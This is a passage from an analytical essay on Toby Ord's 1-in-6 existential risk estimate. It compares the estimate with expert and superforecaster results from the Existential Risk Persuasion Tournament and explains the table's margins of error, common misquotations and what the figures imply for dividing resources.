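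In his database, Aird converted eight estimates of total risk to a common period of a century. Their median is 17.6%, almost the same as Ord's 17%, but they range from 1.25% to 51% and aren't all estimates of the same thing. The highest comes from the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of lasting to 2100. Another seems to be for global catastrophes, which humanity might survive. A third is Ord's own estimate. Without these three, the median falls to about 7% (this calculation is not Aird's).

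The database's estimates for AI range from Fodor's 0.05% to AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris's 50%, a factor of 1,000. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, thought that failing to align AI reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%, the same figure as Ord's. He also said, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

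Most of the estimates in the database come from people who had no particular reward for accuracy and nobody to debate with. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to provide both rewards and debate in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. In an ordinary tournament, organisers score the forecasts once the events have happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argue that this works poorly for existential risk because feedback on accuracy comes very slowly and good substitutes for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

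The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology or existential risk in general. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second round of debate and new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

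The organisers paid for persuasive written arguments. For dates after 2030 they also used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards participants for predicting what the others will say. They asked for all-things-considered forecasts, so the results can be compared with Ord's 1 in 6. They counted a fall in the world's population to below 5,000 as extinction.

The table puts the median forecasts beside Ord's rows. The medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* and the comments below it, from a post on the AI results that Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, and from Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

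| Source of risk | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 17% | 6% | 1% |
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Ord may barely disagree with the experts about AI. Adjusted to 2100, his estimates are 8.1% for AI and 2.7% for engineered pandemics. The experts' medians would match both if a little over a third of the existential catastrophes he counts were extinctions, which seems quite possible. To match the superforecasters' medians, the share would have to be about 1 in 20 for AI and 1 in 270 for engineered pandemics, so different definitions alone probably can't explain those gaps.

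The organisers also asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The biology experts put the chance of an engineered pathogen causing one by 2100 at 3%, about the same as Ord's chance that such a pathogen destroys humanity's potential. Ord must therefore either think these disasters are far more likely than the experts do, or think that humanity would recover from almost none of them. Since he is fairly optimistic about recovery, he probably thinks they are more likely. The same comparison doesn't work for AI, because an AI system could take control of the future without killing a tenth of humanity.

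The pathogen figures deserve less weight than the others. The institute's funders worried that a debate about engineered pathogens might spread dangerous ideas, so participants gave these forecasts only in surveys before and after the tournament, without written reasons. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey. The original group of 14 included eight graduate students, and Williams warns that the group did not represent the field.

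Hadshar writes that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between AI, nuclear war and natural risks, and differ only on the size of the risks. That is roughly true of nuclear war and natural risks. But Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' ratio is only about five. The superforecasters also rate nuclear war as seven times as likely to cause extinction as engineered pathogens, whereas Ord rates engineered pandemics 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war. Someone choosing which risk to work on would therefore set different priorities depending on whose estimates they used.

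### Why four months of argument changed so little

In their written arguments about AI, the teams raised many of the same points as Ord and Fodor. Sceptics doubted that current methods would lead to advanced AI, and said that people would defend themselves. They also argued that killing nearly everyone would be extremely difficult, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. This last argument is a good reason for a low estimate of extinction risk, but it is only a weak objection to Ord's estimate, since people in remote places could survive and still have no say in humanity's future.

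*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the superforecasters and experts barely changed their views, despite the rewards for sharing good arguments. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) calls this the most puzzling scientific question to come out of the tournament. On extinction from engineered pathogens, the two groups moved apart. The superforecasters' median estimate fell by a factor of ten between the two surveys, while the experts' rose slightly, though half of the experts had dropped out by the second survey.

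Some participants gave practical explanations in the comments below the institute's announcement. One thought comment threads were a poor place to settle such complicated questions and had wanted to set up calls. Another lost motivation because everything took so long and feedback often arrived after more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details. Across the whole tournament, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out.

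Participants' different starting points may matter more. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear war, although the evidence about the three has little in common. This suggests that many participants already had a general view of how dangerous the world is, and hearing the same arguments would not have removed the differences between those views.

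The participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates. The median for extinction from AI was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. Hadshar notes that this would be a reason to trust low estimates if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at predicting the distant future, but nobody knows whether they are. The superforecasters' advantage also came entirely from predicting one another. They are a small community who often discuss forecasts together, so they may just know how their colleagues think.

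### What the first results show

By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

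Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%.

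An earlier experiment had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress by the widest margin, and still did in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved.

The experts' forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters' on climate technology, so their better results on AI don't necessarily show that they understand technology better. Hydrogen from renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Both groups also expected machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air than they were, and the experts' forecast was nearly twice the superforecasters'. The experts may just expect technology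 in general to advance quickly, which would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

The most important result for the long-term forecasts is that the institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of existential risk. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules do well over two or three years because most things carry on as before, but they would be little use for predicting a catastrophe that has never happened.

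The next large set of questions will resolve in 2030, but the absence of a catastrophe by then will barely help us judge which group's forecast was better. The experts put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.35%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%. Someone who considered the two figures equally plausible, and then saw 2030 pass safely, should favour the superforecasters' figure by about 50.1% to 49.9% (the calculation is not the institute's).

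The underestimates of AI progress are more informative, because they suggest that the superforecasters expected advanced AI too late. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 was 1%, compared with 0.225% for extinction from AI without the assumption. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%. Correcting the superforecasters' timing would therefore multiply their estimate by four or five but still leave it far below Ord's. The short-term questions did not test the other reasons for the gap. Ord estimated the risk of existential catastrophe, which is broader than extinction, and the two sides disagree about what would happen once such AI existed.

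### Why agreement is weak evidence

Many estimates made after *The Precipice* are close to Ord's. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports another result from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or something equally bad. That outcome is closer to Ord's "existential catastrophe" than extinction alone is, so the result seems to support his estimate of 1 in 10.

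However, later estimators could have taken the figure from Ord. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, Aird says that just learning Ord's views moved his own "quite significantly" towards them, because Ord had thought about the subject for much longer. This is sensible, but if many people do it and then publish their estimates, a reader may count one person's judgement many times. Aird therefore asks people to report their "independent impressions", meaning what they would think if they ignored everyone else's estimates.

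People can also anchor on a number they have seen, settling near it without meaning to. The tournament's documents on AI risk mentioned Ord's 10%. One participant, who put extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated Ord's figure as the pessimists' position and had not wanted to go above it. Four of the seven earlier figures in the documents were 5%, not far from the experts' final median of 3%.

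A simple model shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a consensus. Suppose *n* people estimate a risk, each with a typical error of one order of magnitude, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. If we average their estimates on a logarithmic scale, the typical error of the average, in orders of magnitude, is

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With ten people whose errors are independent, the error falls to about 0.32. If ρ is 0.8, it falls only to 0.91, so averaging ten estimates is barely more accurate than using one. Nobody knows what ρ is for existential risk, but Aird warns that many of the people in his database had probably seen each other's figures and talked to each other at length.

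The 2008 survey avoids part of this problem, because nobody at the conference could have read a book published 12 years later. But earlier work could also have influenced Ord. Bostrom, who helped run the survey, later wrote *Superintelligence*, and Ord's main scenario for AI is much like the one in that book. The two sets of figures may therefore share a source, even though neither was copied from the other.

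### Why disagreement doesn't settle it

The superforecasters' low figures are a better test of Ord's table than another estimate of 10% from someone in his circle, because they are more independent of him. About 42% of the tournament's experts said they had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that experts willing to spend months debating existential risk are unusually open to strange ideas, which would make them more worried than experts in general.

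But selection can bias estimates in either direction. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that those who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least concerned. Perhaps people become worried as they learn more, or perhaps only worried people bother to learn. If learning causes the worry, a panel with few connections to the field would give estimates that are too low.

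The superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that resolved within about two years, so Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records apply to them too. A commenter on the institute's announcement observed that several other forecasters who had done especially well in public competitions, including the team Samotsvety, gave higher estimates for AI catastrophe than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that this sample was very small and possibly biased.

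The dispute mattered less to how participants would allocate resources. The organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 and 100 new researchers between the risks. Both groups gave AI the largest share of each, even though the superforecasters put the chance that it would cause extinction this century at less than 1 in 250.

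## Reading and quoting the table

Comparisons with other estimates can't show whether Ord's figures are right, so readers need to know how accurate he claims they are. He attached several warnings to the table, which people often omit when they repeat the figures.

### What Ord asks of the reader

In the book's first chapter, Ord explains why readers should not expect precise numbers. Existential risks are too complex for simple mathematics, and they are unprecedented, so nobody can estimate their probability from past frequency. He gives figures anyway, but treats them as open to revision.

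His warnings in the chapter with the table, which Aird quotes in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, are blunter. Ord asks readers not to take the numbers as completely objective or precise, because he only means to show the right order of magnitude. He also told Wiblin and colleagues that the table's figure for a risk doesn't summarize the pages he spends on it. Someone can therefore accept everything he writes about a risk and still reject his number for it.

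It would be wrong to credit scientists with the table's one in a million estimate of existential risk from asteroids, because that figure also depends on Ord's own guesses about deflection and survival.

### The factor of three

Ord says in the table's caption that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. A commenter on Aird's essay explained that the factor of three probably comes from rounding to the nearest power of ten. On a logarithmic scale, the halfway point between two consecutive powers of ten is √10, or about 3.16, times the lower one, so rounding can change a figure by up to that factor. Ord's 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war could therefore stand for any credence between about 1 in 3,200 and 1 in 320.

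If the commenter is right, the caption restates Ord's claim about orders of magnitude. But then rounding alone could use up the whole margin. If Ord's credence for nuclear war were 1 in 400, he would print 1 in 1,000, which would be 2.5 times too low even if he had judged the danger perfectly.

Three rows don't fit this explanation, because Ord puts engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks at 1 in 30 each and other anthropogenic risks at 1 in 50. He had good reason to be more exact here, since strict rounding would have turned 1 in 30 into 1 in 10 and 1 in 50 into 1 in 100. If the risks were independent, this would have raised the total from 17.8% to 28%. (The calculations in this section are illustrations and not Ord's.) The caption gives every row the same margin, so the extra detail doesn't mean that he knows more about these three risks than about the others. Readers shouldn't make much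 of the difference between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50.

The table below applies the margin to some of the rows. The total combines all eleven rows on the assumption that the risks are independent and that every row is wrong in the same direction. Its middle figure is therefore 18% rather than 17%, which is Ord's 1 in 6.

| Source of risk | Three times lower | Using Ord's figures | Three times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
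| Unaligned AI | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1.1% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
| Nuclear war | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Total, if the risks are independent | 6% | 18% | 47% |

If the errors in different rows were unrelated, they would partly cancel out, and the total would probably be well inside this range. But Ord may be too worried or too relaxed about danger in general, which would push all his figures the same way. The forecasting tournament gives some reason to suspect this, since participants who gave high estimates for one risk tended to give high estimates for the others.

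### Whether the margin is wide enough

Aird found a factor of three surprisingly precise. He also pointed out that the possible errors aren't symmetrical, since the true figure for AI could be 100 times lower than 1 in 10 but can't be 100 times higher. He wondered whether Ord meant only that errors of a factor of three would be unsurprising, and that much larger ones were also possible.

The commenter replied that a credence isn't accurate or inaccurate the way a measurement is. People could check whether events to which Ord gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, but they would have to use more ordinary events and hope the result carried over to existential risks. On this view, the factor of three describes how much Ord thinks new information could change his estimates.

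Aird agreed that the figures were credences, but that was what had surprised him, because he doubted that Ord should expect his credences to change so little. He also thought that people can criticise credences, because some are more reasonable than others on the same evidence. Ord had argued in earlier work that people should allow for the chance that their whole way of modelling a problem is wrong, and Aird thought this should widen the margin.

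Aird's argument seems stronger. The commenter explains what the margin means, but not why it should be a factor of three rather than thirty. A factor of three also fits badly with Ord's own view that his largest figures could change a great deal with only a little more evidence. It seems best to treat it as the minimum error to expect, especially for AI and engineered pandemics.

*A critique of The Precipice*, by four people who had spent seven weeks on the chapter containing the table, is even more sceptical. They found no evidence that forecasts are useful more than about five years ahead, and thought Ord should have documented which experts he relied on and how good their judgement was. But they couldn't agree on whether unreliable probabilities are better than none.

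### Extinction, sums and frequencies

The most common mistake is to call the total a chance of extinction. Wiblin did this when he introduced the table, and he also treated the total as the sum of the rows. The interview's web page also says humanity has "a 1 in 6 chance of being extinguished this century".

Even careful articles can misstate the table's estimates. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* has "existential catastrophe" in its headline, calls the estimate "very rough", and explains that a disaster could kill billions of people without being existential, but it wrongly describes the 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war as the chance of such a war "ending humanity".

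Describing Ord's figures as estimates of extinction can make them seem less plausible. Another commenter on Aird's essay thought they were too high because a disaster would struggle to kill people in remote villages, in submarines and on the International Space Station. Aird replied that the estimates cover more than extinction. If only those people were left, civilisation might never recover, or a much smaller disaster might kill them. The commenter's point is a reason to doubt a high estimate of extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt Ord's figures.

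People can also mistake the 1 in 6 for a measured frequency. In *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, the data scientist Steven Stern compares it to a weather forecast. If a forecaster often gives a 1 in 6 chance of rain, anyone can check whether it rains on about one in six of those days, but nobody can do this for the end of humanity. Ord's comparison with Russian roulette may encourage the mistake, because a player knows how many chambers the revolver has and how many are loaded. The comparison shows how large Ord thinks the risk is, but it also suggests that he knows the odds the way a player does, which he says he doesn't.

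Stern thinks asteroids come closest to an exception, since scientists can count how many have hit the Moon. He contrasts Ord's 1 in 1,000,000 with a 2022 calculation by Jean-Marc Salotti that puts the chance of an extinction-level impact in the next century at about 1 in 300 million. The two figures measure different things, because Ord's row also includes comets and covers a permanent collapse of civilisation as well as extinction.

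Stern distinguishes between calibration, which is whether the probabilities are correct, and discrimination, which is whether they put the risks in the right order. He sees no basis for thinking that Ord's figures are well calibrated, and suggests reading them as a ranking. He is right that nobody can demonstrate their calibration, but a ranking leaves out most of what Ord wanted to tell people. If Ord had made every figure a thousand times smaller, the order would be the same, but the total would be about 1 in 6,000, and most readers would reasonably react very differently.

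Stern also remarks that 1 in 6 has the right psychological effect for a public argument. People might ignore 1 in 100, and 1 in 3 might make them panic or dismiss the author as a crank. This may help explain why the figure spread, but it isn't much evidence that Ord chose it for effect, because he had already given the same figure in his 2018 conversation with MacAskill for EA Global, whose audience was used to discussing such risks.

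When an event has no long record, one way to test its estimated probability is to look for smaller versions of it. The commenter who mentioned the space station asked why, if engineered pandemics and the table's two vaguest rows each carry a risk of about 3%, we don't often see disasters of these kinds that kill a tenth of humanity. Several historical plagues killed more than 10% of the people in the places they reached, and none killed everyone.

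Others replied that most of the danger comes from technologies that don't exist yet or aren't yet widespread, so the lack of smaller disasters so far shows little. One also argued that some dangers have no smaller version, because an AI system with the means and motive to kill a tenth of humanity could probably kill everyone. Aird saw no strong evidence for this and expected smaller disasters to come first in most cases. If he is right, people will eventually be able to check part of the table. For example, if genetic engineering had been cheap and widespread for decades without serious attacks or accidents, that would be a good reason to lower the figure for engineered pandemics.

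### Comparing rows and dividing money

Ord's margin of error matters more when comparing rows, because if two figures could each be wrong by a factor of three, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of nine. Ord rates AI as three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics, but within his margins it could be from a third as dangerous to 27 times as dangerous. His ratio of 100 between AI and nuclear war could be as low as 11 or as high as 900. Someone who trusts the margins can be confident in his ranking of AI above nuclear war, but not in his ranking of AI above engineered pandemics.

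Earlier comparisons of risks had similar problems. *Implications of excessive precision for risk comparisons* (Hassenzahl, 2006) reviewed five influential publications that combined findings from different sources and implied a clear order of risks. Critics of all five argued at the time that contradictory orders were at least as plausible, though they didn't propose a better one. The criticism led to one publication being withdrawn. Later authors still used the original findings uncritically, while some opponents used the criticisms to discredit quantitative risk analysis altogether.

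Hassenzahl thinks both outcomes are bad. He recommends avoiding excessive precision, discussing uncertainty explicitly, and distinguishing plausible estimates from expected values. Ord does well on the first two but less well on the third, because the table doesn't show that a figure may be an average pulled up by a few high possibilities. Writers who quote his "1 in 6" as "16.7%" also add precision that he left out, making a rough judgement sound like the result of a calculation.

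Even if the table had no errors, it wouldn't show where to spend money. *A critique of The Precipice* quotes Ord's statement that the probabilities alone are "insufficient for determining which risks should get the most attention". He also wants people to consider how neglected each risk is and how tractable it is, meaning how much a given effort would reduce it.

Suppose that a million dollars would remove 1% of the risk from AI or 4% of the risk from engineered pandemics. On Ord's figures, spending it on AI would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and spending it on pandemics would lower it by 0.13, so the smaller risk would be the better choice. The critique suggests that AI may be harder to make progress on, since researchers understand the biological dangers better and can already name many of the engineering and policy problems to solve.

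When nobody knows which risks are more tractable, Ord recommends that the world divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to the total. Based on the table's rows, about 53% of the money would go to AI, 18% to engineered pandemics and 0.5% to nuclear war. The critique objects that he gives no proof of this rule. The rule holds if every doubling of the money spent on a risk removes the same fraction of it. The benefit of an extra dollar is then proportional to *p*/*x*, where *p* is the size of the risk and *x* is the amount already spent, and the best division makes *p*/*x* equal for every risk.

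The rule describes what the whole world should spend. A single donor should give wherever spending falls furthest short of that level, so the best place to donate can change even if the table doesn't. For example, Ord reported in 2024 that the MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had withdrawn from the field. Its withdrawal made this work more neglected, whatever the size of the risk.

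### Why a yearly figure misleads

Some people convert the total to a yearly rate so that they can compare it with other risks. If the risk were the same every year, it would be

1 − (5/6)^(1/100) ≈ 0.0018, or 0.18% a year

Aird's slightly higher annual figure of 0.19% comes from starting with the rounded 17%. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes a constant risk, and Ord expects the risk to grow as technology matures. If it rose steadily from zero and still came to 1 in 6 over the century, the chance of a catastrophe in the first ten years would total about 0.18%, compared with 1.8% at a constant rate. A world that survived the first ninety years would face a risk of about 3.4% in the last ten.

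Assuming a constant rate also makes the years since 2020 seem more reassuring than they are. A constant rate implies about a 1.1% chance of a catastrophe in the first six years, while a steadily rising danger implies less than 0.1%. Getting through those years safely is therefore little reason to lower the estimate.

### How current the table is

The figures are Ord's estimates from when he finished the book, some months before it came out in March 2020. In a February 2024 talk, he discussed climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI but gave no new numbers. He explained that he had rounded the originals, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and that none had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, and he saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI.

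The greatest danger from climate change comes from the most extreme warming, which now looks less likely. Emissions are heading for a path between the two lowest of the four main ones scientists had considered, well below the worst. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has also narrowed its likely range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C.

The nuclear risk rose partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought nuclear powers closer to war. Ord also noted that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in 2026 and couldn't be renewed. He expected stockpiles to start growing after decades of decline. He had kept the nuclear figure low partly because scientists knew of no way a war fought with the existing arsenals could cause extinction, but this is less reassuring if the arsenals become much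 larger.

These changes could matter without altering the table. Ord would have to put the nuclear risk above about 1 in 320 before it rounded to 1 in 100, so he could still print 1 in 1,000 for both nuclear war and climate change, even though he thinks the two risks have moved in opposite directions. In his 2026 interview with Wiblin, he also gave a newer forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. That forecast affects one of the two factors behind the AI row, but it isn't a new estimate for the row.

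### A model sentence

Anyone quoting the table should give its date and number. The page number is less useful, because the British edition has the table on page 167 while *A critique of The Precipice* places it on page 141. A sentence that includes the most important qualifications might read:

> In *The Precipice* (2020, Table 6.1), Toby Ord roughly estimated a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential) within 100 years. The estimate is his own and allows for the efforts he expected people to make to prevent such a catastrophe. He warned that his figures could easily be three times too high or too low.
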